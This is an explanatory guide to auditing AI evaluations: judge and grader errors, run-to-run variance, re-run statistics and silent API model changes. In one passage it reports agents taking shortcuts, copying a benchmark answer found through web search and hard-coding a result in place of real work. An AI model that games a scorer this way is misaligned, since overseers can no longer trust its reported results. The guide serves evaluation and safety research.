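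These scores mattered for safety as well as marketing. OpenAI uses coding evaluations to help decide whether a model is safe to release. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the Center for AI Safety would track SWE-Bench Pro on its public dashboard. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), after finding faults in the benchmark's predecessor, but withdrew the recommendation five months later.

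#### Judge models that overlook damage

A judge model needs a different kind of test, because nobody can read its scoring rule in the code. The judge in Fetanat's main experiment failed badly. The experiment repeated an earlier evaluation of Qwen-2.5-7B and two versions of it with extra training, one rewarded for passing tests and the other for getting high scores from a judge. Each model wrote programs for 421 problems, and a larger Qwen model judged the programs without running them.

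In the original run, fewer than 1% of each model's answers were invalid Python. In the repeat, the original model was as reliable as before, but 63% of one trained version's answers and 67% of the other's were invalid. Most of the invalid answers had an unmatched closing bracket, which prevents a program from running. Yet the judge's score for the version trained to get high scores from a judge fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%.

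The judge approved 61% of that version's invalid answers. The scoring rule hid the damage further, because a problem counted as solved if the judge approved any of 32 attempts. A syntax check, which takes almost no computing power, exposed the judge's errors. With one attempt per problem, ignoring approvals of invalid code lowered that version's score by 40.5 points and the original model's by 0.2.

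Fetanat could not determine why the answers had become worse, because records of the original model files and settings were incomplete. This is one incident with fairly old and small models, so it does not show how often judges fail in this way. But any reviewer can copy one of the study's experiments. Fetanat added an extra bracket to between about 10% and 60% of the original model's answers, and the judge's score changed by at most 0.24 points. A reviewer of a safety evaluation could likewise replace some harmful replies with refusals or nonsense. If the score hardly changes, the judge is not measuring what the paper reports.

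#### Graders that mistake a reply for compliance

In safeguard tests, the grader has to determine whether the model complied with a harmful request. The simplest graders search for keywords. They might count a reply containing "I can't help with that" as a refusal and any other reply as compliance, even one that is vague, off topic or useless to an attacker.

Failure-First's *The evaluation paradox* reports the accuracy of one keyword grader in the project's own tests of attacks on models. The grader was right 95% of the time when it recorded a refusal, but only 12% of the time when it recorded compliance. Suppose this grader marks 50 of 100 replies as compliance. The reported jailbreak success rate would be 50%, but the model would really have complied in only 6 of those 50 replies, and in two or three of the 50 marked as refusals. With an accurate grader, the reported rate for the same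 model and attack would be about 9%.

The figures come from the project's log of its own mistakes, and other keyword graders may do much better. Still, an error this large is easy to find, since a reviewer who read 50 replies marked as compliance could expect about 44 to be marked wrongly. Reviewers should sample each kind of verdict separately, because a sample made up mostly of refusals would have made this grader look excellent.

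### Errors, refusals and timeouts

Some attempts end without a real answer, and the harness has to count them somehow. The reviewer should ask for a table of how every attempt ended, with separate totals for successes, wrong answers, refusals, crashes and timeouts. If the log only has "pass" and "fail", someone will have to rebuild the table from the transcripts.

Time limits accounted for the 20-point gap between GPT-5.4's Terminal-Bench scores with Codex and with Terminus-2. The sign of this problem is a large share of failed runs that hit the limit while the agent was still making progress.

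Refusals need care because their meaning depends on the claim. If a model refuses 30 of 100 tasks in a test of dangerous capability, the score can't show what the model could do on those 30, whether the harness drops them or counts them as failures. OpenAI recommends that reports state how many samples refusals affected. It is better to test with lowered safeguards where the developer allows it, as some outside cyber evaluators have done with OpenAI's models. The reviewer then has to make sure nobody presents the result as the behaviour of the public product.

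In a safeguard test, a harness failure can be mistaken for a successful defense. If a network error stops an attack halfway and the scorer records that no harmful content appeared, the attack is counted as blocked. The reviewer can search the log for attempts with an error or an empty reply and check how the harness scored them.

### Aggregation

The reviewer should recompute the final percentage from the verdicts on individual items, then check whether the formula suits the claim, especially the number of attempts it counts per problem. In Fetanat's second run, the judge's scores for the original model and the version trained to please a judge were 16.0 points apart with one attempt per problem but only 0.7 apart with 128, although both calculations used the same answers and verdicts. When Fetanat ran the programs against tests, the gap was 22.3 points with one attempt and still 15.9 with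 128.

When an evaluation counts any success among many attempts, a lenient scorer has more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly approves 5% of bad answers, and its mistakes are independent, a model that gives 32 bad answers has a 1 − 0.95³² chance, or about 81%, of appearing to solve the problem. Counting any success is reasonable when an attacker can try repeatedly and tell which attempt worked, but it requires a scorer that almost never accepts a wrong answer.

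When a result compares two models, the reviewer should also check whether the uncertainty calculation accounts for both models having answered the same questions. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) recommends taking the difference between the two models' scores on each question. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of those differences divided by the square root of the number of questions.

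Suppose one model is honest on 186 of 300 MASK items (62%) and another on 171 (57%). Treating the results as unrelated gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −3 to 13 points, so the models might be equally honest. But if the models differ on only 45 of those items, with the better model ahead on 30 and behind on 15, the paired calculation gives an interval of about 1 to 9 points, which is moderate evidence of a real difference.

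### Transcripts of failures and surprising successes

Transcripts come last because they take the longest to read, and by then the reviewer knows what to look for. Among the failures, tasks that no model has solved are a good place to start. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* describes selecting 82 tasks from 6,627 candidates in 54 existing benchmarks. It reports that the hard part was telling difficult tasks from broken ones, and that a task no leading agent can solve is often broken.

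Successes need as much attention, particularly when a model finishes unusually fast, solves a task that stronger models fail, or passes a test the reviewer already suspects. Researchers at Princeton University used software to analyse 2,184 agent transcripts from nine benchmarks. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes two of the shortcuts they found. Claude Sonnet 3.7 came across a benchmark's dataset in a web search and took the answer from it. DeepSeek V3, which had to reproduce a paper's results, could not get a file to work and answered with a hard-coded value. A scorer that checks only the final answer can't distinguish either case from real work. Such shortcuts can matter a great deal, as METR found when it corrected its estimate for GPT-5.4.

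The rarer the problem a reviewer needs to rule out, the more transcripts they need to read. If a reviewer reads 30 successes chosen at random and finds no shortcuts, as many as 10% of all successes could still involve shortcuts, because at that rate a sample of 30 would contain none about 4% of the time. Reading the most suspicious transcripts finds problems sooner but does not show how common they are, so a reviewer who wants to correct the score also needs a random sample.

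### How Inspect Evals reviews contributions

Inspect Evals shows how a project can carry out much of this procedure before it publishes an evaluation. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive describe its first eight months, when volunteers adapted published benchmarks for the Inspect framework. They worked in five-week groups of five to ten engineers under one project manager.

Each volunteer first wrote a plan covering the evaluation's scope, method and scoring, and how to check that it worked. The project manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before anyone wrote the code. This is a good time to find a scorer that doesn't fit the claim, because changing a plan takes far less work than rewriting a finished program.

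The volunteers then worked in pairs and tested each other's code on part of the data. The project required unit tests, small automatic checks of single functions, for any custom tool or scorer. A scorer's unit tests can include the control submissions described above, so that the project reruns them whenever somebody changes the code. Reviewers read the logs, much as UK AISI's evaluation standard requires, and looked for shortcuts and broken tools. They also compared scores with published results.

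Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic tests covered only basic functions and that people had to repeat the manual ones whenever an evaluation changed. They also note that papers often left out settings such as the temperature, so a mismatch with a published score could take a lot of work to explain. The later corrections to MASK's scoring rules show that errors can also survive such a process. Even so, a laboratory could adopt most of the process for a private harness, since it needs only colleagues and a few weeks.

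### What AI reviewers can do

AI models can now do part of this reading, and they have improved quickly. The measures that matter here are recall, the share of real errors that a reviewer finds, and precision, the share of reported errors that are real.

The highest recall so far comes from economics. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) needed a way to check 1,000 papers on the effects of government policies, which their project had generated with AI. They wrote CRED, a classification of the errors such papers can contain, and built a benchmark around it. They then tested 80 AI reviewers, each a particular combination of model and settings. The main test measures how often a reviewer finds the single known error in a paper.

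The best models of early 2025 found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best found about five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The cheapest way to reach 50% recall also cost about 90 times less than a year earlier.

A reviewer that called every sentence an error would have perfect recall, so precision matters too. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured it by having a human expert judge the reported errors. They did this only for Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it, so there is no precision figure for the model that achieved 99% recall. They also found that recall falls when a paper contains more than one error, and that the models' stated confidence is a poor guide to which findings a person should check.

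Other studies show how much false alarms matter. In *SciReview*, experts inserted errors into research texts, and GPT-5.4 found 62% of them on average. Its score fell to 10% when any review with a false alarm got no credit. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports better precision for a GPT-5-based checker that looked for objective mistakes in published machine-learning papers. Experts confirmed 83.2% of the 316 reported mistakes they examined.

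Real but minor errors also take time to sort through. *The Economist* and the company Refine had AI models and a human reviewer check 100 papers accepted by leading economics journals (quoted in Cowen 2026, *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*). They flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

The 99% recall on policy papers may not carry over to harness code. CRED covers the errors of one kind of economics paper, which usually follows a familiar pattern of data, statistical method and estimated effect. A harness fault often lies in a mismatch between separate parts, such as a prompt and a test, or appears only when the program runs. A real harness may also contain many errors, and recall fell when there were many. Results differ even within economics. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes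 an experiment by Alexis Akira Toda on four economic theory papers with known errors, in which no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. The sample was very small and the models came before Codex 5.6 Sol, but the contrast suggests that performance depends heavily on the kind of error.

The SWE-Bench Pro audit is closer to the task. The AI agents could run code and inspect the environment, and they agreed with the engineers about the type of fault in 74% of cases. But they were more lenient, even with a researcher making the final decision. The largest difference was over tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. So the agents were weakest on the type of fault that inflates scores. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that passed the first filter as closely, so the audit does not show how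 many broken tasks the AI missed altogether.

A reviewer can often prove that harness code has a fault, which is an advantage over reviewing an economics paper. An AI reviewer can supply a correct answer that the scorer rejects, or a wrong one that it accepts, and a person can run the example in a few minutes. Asking for such an example with every reported fault makes false alarms much easier to dismiss. Examples help less with doubts about what a test measures, which still require someone who knows the subject.

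## Running the evaluation again and judging whether the results agree

Checking whether a published score came from a lucky run requires running the evaluation again and deciding whether the new score is close enough to the old one. Reading the harness can't show this, though it can expose other problems, such as a scorer that rejects correct answers.

In most computational science, it is easy to judge whether a rerun agrees with the original. When an economics journal's staff run an author's programs on the author's data, they expect to get the numbers in the published table. Even a simulation that uses random numbers can start from a fixed seed so that it draws the same sequence each time. If the result differs, something has changed, such as a file or the version of a library. But a model evaluation can produce a different score with the same code, test items and model, even when nothing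 has gone wrong. The evaluator has to know how much variation to expect before treating a difference as evidence of a fault.

### Why a faithful re-run gives a different score

The most obvious source of variation is random sampling. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running the model draws one token according to those probabilities. If the draw differs early in an answer, everything after it can differ too.

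Outputs also vary at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had sent an open-weight Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

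This happens because the size of a batch of requests changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which affects how it rounds the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. Since batch size depends on how busy the server is, a user can't predict the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a server given exactly the same batches returns the same outputs, which counts against the explanation many people had given, that parallel processors finish in a random order.

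The company rewrote the relevant programs to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. But a speed test that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with the best version of the new programs. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). On a shared server, the slowdown can also affect other users. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request needing this treatment can slow its whole batch and cut throughput by 56%.

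Repeatable output therefore remains an option that someone has to turn on. According to *CoRun* (August 2026), outputs from the standard versions of SGLang and its main rival, vLLM, can still depend on the batch. Even on servers that handle one request at a time, reusing stored work from an earlier prompt can change the answer (*Same Request, Different Answer*, 2026). An evaluator who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can avoid both problems by accepting slower runs. A customer of a commercial API usually can't, because the provider decides how to serve the model.

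An evaluation can also give the same misleading result every time it is run. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five open-weight models on four benchmarks with six programs for running models. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same and set the temperature to zero. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small DeepSeek model scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with another program, Ollama. Each score was the same for all twelve random seeds, so re-running the test with Ollama would have reproduced the low figure.

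In seven of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the highest and lowest scores were more than five points apart. The same DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 points. Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to rounding and partly to default settings that an evaluator could correct. The serving program is in effect part of the harness, so its name and version belong in the run record.

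Agent runs have more opportunities to diverge, because each command changes what the model reads next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models on the 500 software tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, using two agent scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each configuration ten times. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

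Temperature zero did not reduce this spread. With one scaffold, it also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so an evaluator who turns down the temperature to make re-runs agree may measure a weaker system. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also advises against the practice because it can turn randomness within each question into extra variation between questions, which repeated runs cannot average away. For example, suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, it gets each question either always right or always wrong.

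### How much variation to expect

The standard error measures how far chance typically moves a result. Suppose a model passes a fraction p of n independent items. The result on one item has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging over n items divides the variance by n. The standard error of the success rate is the square root:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

When two runs are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference between them is:

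SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

A score from 200 items with a 30% success rate has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. If two evaluators independently draw 200 random items from the same large pool, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large, or about 4.6 points.

Most re-runs use the same items, which removes part of this variation because a hard item is hard both times. What remains is the variation in the model's results on each item. If the model passes a particular item with probability q, its result on that item has a variance of q(1 − q). The average of these values over all the items is the within-item variance, w, and the formula becomes:

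SE of difference on the same items = √(2w / n)

For example, suppose a model always solves 28 of the 200 items, never solves 108 and has an even chance of solving the other 64. It scores 30% on average. Only those 64 vary, each with a variance of 0.25, so w is 64 × 0.25 / 200, or 0.08. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.16 / 200), or about 2.8 points.

A within-item variance of 0.08 is realistic for an agent. At its normal temperature, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% with one scaffold and 34.4% with the other, and its ten scores had standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.5 points. On 500 tasks, those standard deviations imply within-item variances of roughly 0.05 and 0.11.

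An evaluator who has the verdict on each item doesn't need to guess w. If m items change verdict between two faithful runs, the standard error of the difference is about √m / n. In the example, about half of the 64 uncertain items would change, which gives √32 / 200, again 2.8 points. Chance should produce about as many changes from pass to fail as from fail to pass, so a lopsided count suggests a fault, and the transcripts of the changed items are the ones to read first.

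Verdicts on individual items are much more informative than total scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated five runs of a 100-question test and estimated the run-to-run variance, first from the five totals and then from the individual answers. The estimate from the totals was about 500 times as variable. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that calculates standard errors from a table of item-level results.

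The right formula depends on the claim being checked. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all the similar items it could have included. The same-items formula works for checking whether a published score was right for its own test. For a claim about what a model can do on tasks of that kind, the formula must also account for which items were chosen.

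That allowance is larger when items come in related groups, such as ten rewordings of one harmful request, because the test has fewer independent items than it seems to. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

### Testing the five-point rule

Under the Inspect Evals rule for new versions of published evaluations, contributors run a leading model on part of the data and investigate if the score differs from the published one by more than 5%. Abbas and colleagues, who describe the rule, don't specify whether the 5% means percentage points or a proportion of the published score. If the published score is 30%, a proportional limit would be only 1.5 points, and a perfectly faithful re-run on the same 200 items would exceed that limit about 60% of the time, so percentage points are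 the more workable reading.

Even so, the rule often gives the wrong answer. With two separate samples of 200 items, the five-point limit is 5 / 4.6, or about 1.09 standard errors, so about 28% of faithful re-runs would fail by chance alone. If both runs use the same 200 items, the limit is 1.77 standard errors and the failure rate falls to about 8%.

Suppose the new code contains an error that raises scores by four points. If both runs use the same items, the gap between their scores is four points on average, and the re-run passes unless chance adds at least one more point. One point is 0.35 standard errors, so the faulty code passes about 64% of the time.

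Contributors to Inspect Evals often fall between these two cases, because they may test a random 10 to 20% of the items and compare the result with a published score for the full set. With 200 items out of 1,000, and the same assumptions as before, the standard error is about 3.2 points and a faithful version fails about 11% of the time. If the original authors have published their item-level verdicts, the contributor can compare the same 200 items and get the 8% figure without running more items.

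The rule is still useful because it would catch almost any 15-point error like the one in the MMLU dispute, and a failure only leads to an investigation. But a pass is weak evidence that the code is right.

### What more items and repeated runs buy

The obvious remedy is to collect more data. In the table, the true success rate is 30%, the within-item variance is 0.08 and the limit stays at five points. Each attempt at an item costs a hypothetical 50 cents.

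| Comparison | Standard error of difference | Faithful re-run fails | Four-point error passes | Cost of re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 50 items, one run each | 5.7 points | 38% | 51% | $25 |
| Separate samples of 200, one run each | 4.6 points | 28% | 56% | $100 |
| Same 200 items, one run each | 2.8 points | 8% | 64% | $100 |
| Same 200 items, one published run and four new ones | 2.2 points | 3% | 67% | $400 |
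| Same 200 items, four runs each | 1.4 points | Under 0.1% | 76% | $400 |
| Same 800 items, one run each | 1.4 points | Under 0.1% | 76% | $400 |

More data nearly eliminates false alarms, but it also makes the four-point error more likely to pass. With enough data, the measured gap would almost always be close to four points, which is within the limit. Paying for more data improves the chance of finding the error only if the evaluator also tightens the limit or tests whether the difference is zero.

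An 80% chance of detecting a four-point error with a conventional 5% significance test requires a standard error of about 1.4 points. If both sides use the same items, each needs around 785 attempts, or about four runs of 200 items. With separate samples, each needs about 2,060 items. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so each side would need about nine runs of the whole benchmark if its within-item variance were similar.

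If the original authors ran 200 items once, their score has a random error of about two points, which the person re-running the evaluation can't reduce by doing more runs. Authors who publish several runs therefore make their work much easier to check.

Abbas and colleagues run 100 items ten times, then choose the number of repeats at which the remaining within-item variance is small compared with the variation between items. This is sensible for estimating how a model would do on new items. But it gives too few repeats for a check on the same items, where the variation between items cancels out and each further run on both sides of the comparison still helps.

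Repeated runs also show how consistently a model solves each task, which an average hides. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average over five attempts, but it solved 15.5% on every attempt and 52.9% on at least one. The 52.9% figure matters more if an attacker can keep trying. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers who run each task five times recommend reporting how much the results on each task vary. They argue that developers can work on an agent that always fails the same tasks, but that unpredictable failures are harder to guard against.

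Rerunning agent evaluations can be expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens for 60,000 attempts, or about 426,000 tokens per attempt. At that rate, four runs of 200 items would use about 340 million tokens. Inspect Evals lets contributors limit themselves to $100 or to 10–20% of the data, which covers one run of 200 items in the table's example.

Some checks take less compute than a re-run and avoid its noise. If the suspected fault is in a scorer written in ordinary code, re-scoring the same stored outputs with the old and new versions reveals even a one-point error. For multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, Miller recommends using the probability the model gives to the correct answer instead of a sampled answer, which removes the sampling noise from one run. A re-run is then needed only to test how the harness generates answers.

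### How far independent implementations differ

The calculations so far assume that the second evaluator reproduces every detail, which people who write their own harness rarely manage. To compare their new language models with four earlier ones, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *dQwen3.5*, tested the earlier models with their own harness in a September 2026 check and compared 18 scores with the published figures.

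The median gap between the rerun and published scores was about two points, and 16 of the 18 rerun scores were within five points. The other two were more than 13 points below the published scores. Dream-7B scored 44.5% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, against a published 57.9%. Dream-Coder-7B scored 62.4% on MBPP, against a published 75.9%.

Xue and colleagues attribute both large gaps to how the original evaluators generated answers and processed them before scoring. Dream-7B's developers sampled answers at random and passed them through a separate clean-up program, while Xue and colleagues always chose the most confident token. The second gap, of 13.5 points, may also come partly from the test items. According to a note to the comparison, Dream-Coder's developers used a 378-problem version of MBPP with no worked examples, whereas Xue and colleagues used 500 problems and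 three examples.

Small choices can also affect scores. When the team replaced MBPP's usual markers around the answer with the ordinary formatting for Python code, scores changed by between −1.4 and +6.2 points, with the smallest model gaining the most.

The median gap of two points is encouraging, but it comes from mathematics, coding and knowledge tests of models with public weights. Gaps may be larger for agent evaluations and jailbreak tests, which have more parts that two teams could build differently. The median is also a poor guide to any particular score. One of the 17 comparisons had a gap of 13 points, which a reader would not have expected from the other 16.

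### Whether the conclusion survives

Readers often remember which model came first, or whether a score was above a threshold, more than the score itself. These conclusions can hold even when the scores change. Pape and colleagues found that changing the serving program altered the order of the models in only one of 20 comparisons, because most of the models' scores were far apart. The exception was on the science test GPQA, where one program reversed two models with close scores.

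A conclusion can also be weaker than it looks from the numbers. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, audited a ranking from the same study. Eight model variants each listed the rules and conditions in a set of prompts several times, and Sarkar ranked them by how much each one's lists overlapped across runs. The average overlap ranged from 96% for MiniMax-M2.1 to 39% for gpt-oss-120b.

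Sarkar resampled the existing prompts about 10,000 times and ranked the models again on each sample. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the samples, while the top two kept their places in 68% and the middle four in 27 to 48%. MiniMax-M2.1's first place depended on just three prompts.

The ranking also depended on analysis choices that nobody had written down:

- **Merging repeated measurements.** Some prompts had results from more than one round of testing. Preferring the round with the larger budget gave one table, and preferring the earliest gave another, with different scores for four of the eight models. MiniMax-M2.7 rose from sixth to fourth although its own score had not changed. The share of cases in which every run gave the same list fell by 7.1 points, from 27.6% to 20.5%.
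- **The meaning of a tolerance.** To find out how many runs were enough, Sarkar checked when the average length of the lists settled down. The documentation described the tolerance as 5% of the average, but the code used an absolute 0.05 of a list entry. By the first definition 80 of 98 cases settled before the last run, and by the second only 50 did.
- **A time limit.** The software gave up on any answer that took longer than 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure. An earlier version of the study had concluded that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Sarkar withdrew that claim because the time limit was the likelier explanation.

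Only one of seven claims and assumptions in the study remained strongly supported: that gpt-oss-120b was the least consistent model. Sarkar could test the ranking, the merging rule and the tolerance with stored outputs, so these checks took almost no extra resources. This is one small study of an unusual task, and it doesn't show how often rankings fail, but safety evaluations involve the same kinds of choices. Re-running the original analysis code would have repeated all of the study's choices. A reviewer can instead change each choice to a reasonable alternative and see whether the paper's main conclusion still holds.

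### A rule for reporting the result

A fixed limit forces every check to end in a pass or a fail, even when the data can't distinguish the two. A better rule also allows an inconclusive result. Before the re-run, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest difference that would leave the claim unchanged. For a model that scored 30%, a margin of five points is strict enough if the concern begins at 50%, but too loose if it begins at 32%.

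After the re-run, the evaluator calculates the 95% confidence interval for the difference and compares it with the margin. The interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Report | Condition | Example with a five-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The whole interval is within the margin | A gap of 1 point, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.8 |
| Disagreement | The interval excludes zero and extends beyond the margin | A gap of 4 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 6.8 |
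| Inconclusive | The interval includes zero and extends beyond the margin | A gap of 3 points, with an interval from −2.5 to 8.5 |

Under this rule, one run of the same 200 items can never show agreement within five points, because its interval extends about 5.5 points in each direction. The check would be inconclusive even if the two scores were identical. With four runs on each side, the rule would return "agreement" for a faithful re-run about 88% of the time and "disagreement" for a re-run with the four-point coding error about 81% of the time. With the same data, the fixed limit would have missed that error 76% of the time.

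The report should give the gap, the interval, the margin and the number of items and runs, so that readers with a stricter margin can judge for themselves. "Disagreement" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. The cause could be an error in either harness, an unreported setting, a different serving program or a change to the model itself.

The rule depends on a correct standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Solomon Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Sarkar explains that these standard errors leave out variation from the judge model and the wording of prompts. If the published standard error is half what it should be, the interval should be twice as wide.

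*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes two tests from an earlier method by Kaplan (2026) that suit a re-run. The first compares two samples from the same model, which have no real difference between them. If far more than 5% of such comparisons count as disagreements under the rule, the standard error is too small. The second checks whether the rule detects a known difference. For example, an evaluator could make the scorer reject one in five correct answers, which would lower a 30% score by six points.

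## When the model behind the API has changed or been withdrawn

A re-run can produce a different score from the published one because the API no longer serves the same model. Someone who tests a model through an API sees only its replies, and the provider chooses the weights, servers, filters and instructions that produce them. Four kinds of change can affect a score, and each leaves different evidence.

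| What the provider does | What a reviewer sees | What the provider tends to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Points an alias (a name with no fixed version) at a new model | Requests still work, but scores may move | Sometimes a changelog entry |
| Retires a snapshot | Requests fail with an error | The date, some months ahead |
| Serves the same weights differently | Nothing obvious, though some answers may get worse | Seldom anything, unless a fault becomes public |
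| Changes the safeguards or hidden instructions around the model | Refusals change, while ordinary answers may look the same | Often nothing about the exact change |

Some model names that look like snapshots are aliases. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the hosting company Together AI began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model. The company also redirected DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has a date in its name, to DeepSeek-V3.1. Together AI listed both changes in its public changelog, but an evaluation script that used the old names would have kept running. Some APIs return the name of the model that answered, so it is worth checking the log for it.

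A model's retirement is easier to recognise, provided the reviewer reads the error message. In Sarkar's study, the provider returned an error that gave the retirement date. A timeout or a cut-off answer is much weaker evidence that a model is unavailable. When Sarkar tried 11 current models with a tight limit on output length, eight failed to return a valid answer, but all eight succeeded with a higher limit.

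Changes in how a model is served are harder to notice. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three infrastructure bugs that had made Claude's replies worse. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the bugs went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at the peak. Such faults can occur when a routing error sends requests to misconfigured servers. If a model normally solves 60% of tasks and a fault halves its success rate on 16% of requests, its score falls to about 55%. A reviewer who re-runs the test after the repair gets 60% and may suspect the original harness.

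A host might not disclose that it has compressed a model by storing its weights at lower precision. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) looked at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models and found that only two disclosed techniques that alter a model's output.

Safeguards and hidden instructions matter most for refusal rates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which X users received a version of Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. Two evaluators who call the same model may also face different safeguards. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced two special access tiers for approved cybersecurity defenders.

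A consumer product such as ChatGPT adds its own instructions to the model's input, so the model can behave differently there than through the API. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026 but remained in the API. After that, a reviewer could still call GPT-4o but could no longer repeat a test of how ChatGPT behaved with it.

### How long a snapshot lasts

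A dated snapshot protects against the first kind of change for about a year. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* says the company has historically deprecated most models around a year after release. The table lists some current retirement dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and from OpenAI.

| Snapshot | Notice given | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
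| claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 |
| gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 |
| gpt-5.4-nano-2026-03-17 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 |

Each of these models shuts down between 12 and 17 months after the date in its name. NeurIPS took 20 weeks to review papers in 2026, so a model that was six months old when an author submitted could be close to retirement when the paper appeared.

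Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. An older copy of its *Model Deprecations* page gave the period as six months, but Anthropic retired Claude 1 in 2024 only about two months after giving notice. OpenAI gave six months' notice for the two models in the table and, according to its *Deprecations* page, for a group of audio models.

After 22 January 2027, nobody will be able to use Anthropic's API to check how far Terminal-Bench's repairs raised Claude Opus 4.5's score. Models used as judges are also withdrawn. MASK's documentation shows how to use Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, but Anthropic retired that model in February 2026.

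Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude set their own retirement dates, so a reviewer may be able to run a model snapshot there after Anthropic has withdrawn it. The reviewer then has to account for the different host.

When a provider withdraws a model snapshot, it can be unclear what happens to the alias that pointed to it. OpenAI is due to shut down its August 2025 snapshots of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on 11 December 2026. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether the name "gpt-5-mini" would still work after that date and which model it would point to. Anyone who published a score under the undated name faces the same uncertainty.

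Providers also withdraw settings. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. Someone who tested Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature zero now has to call an older version of the API to repeat the run.

### A statistical test for a changed model

Asking a model for its name is a poor way to find out whether it has changed. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models could name their family or developer but rarely their size or compression. A hidden instruction could also make them give a false name. Exact comparison of answers fails too, because answers can differ even when the model is the same. Outputs from commercial hosts never fully matched those from the team's own copies of the same models, even at temperature zero.

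Gao and colleagues instead compare two sets of answers statistically. One set is the reference, which comes either from a trusted copy of the weights or from the same API at an earlier date. Their test works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts. In the main experiments there were 25, each a short passage from Wikipedia that the model had to continue.
2. Collect several continuations of each prompt from the reference and from the API, with the same settings. Gao and colleagues used an average of ten per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long.
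3. Take pairs of continuations of the same prompt, and count the positions at which both have the same token. This count is the pair's similarity.
4. Calculate the average similarity within the reference set, within the API set, and between the two sets.
5. Add the two averages from within the sets and subtract twice the average between them. The result is the distance between the sets.
6. Put all the continuations together, divide them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times.
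7. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the API and the reference differ.

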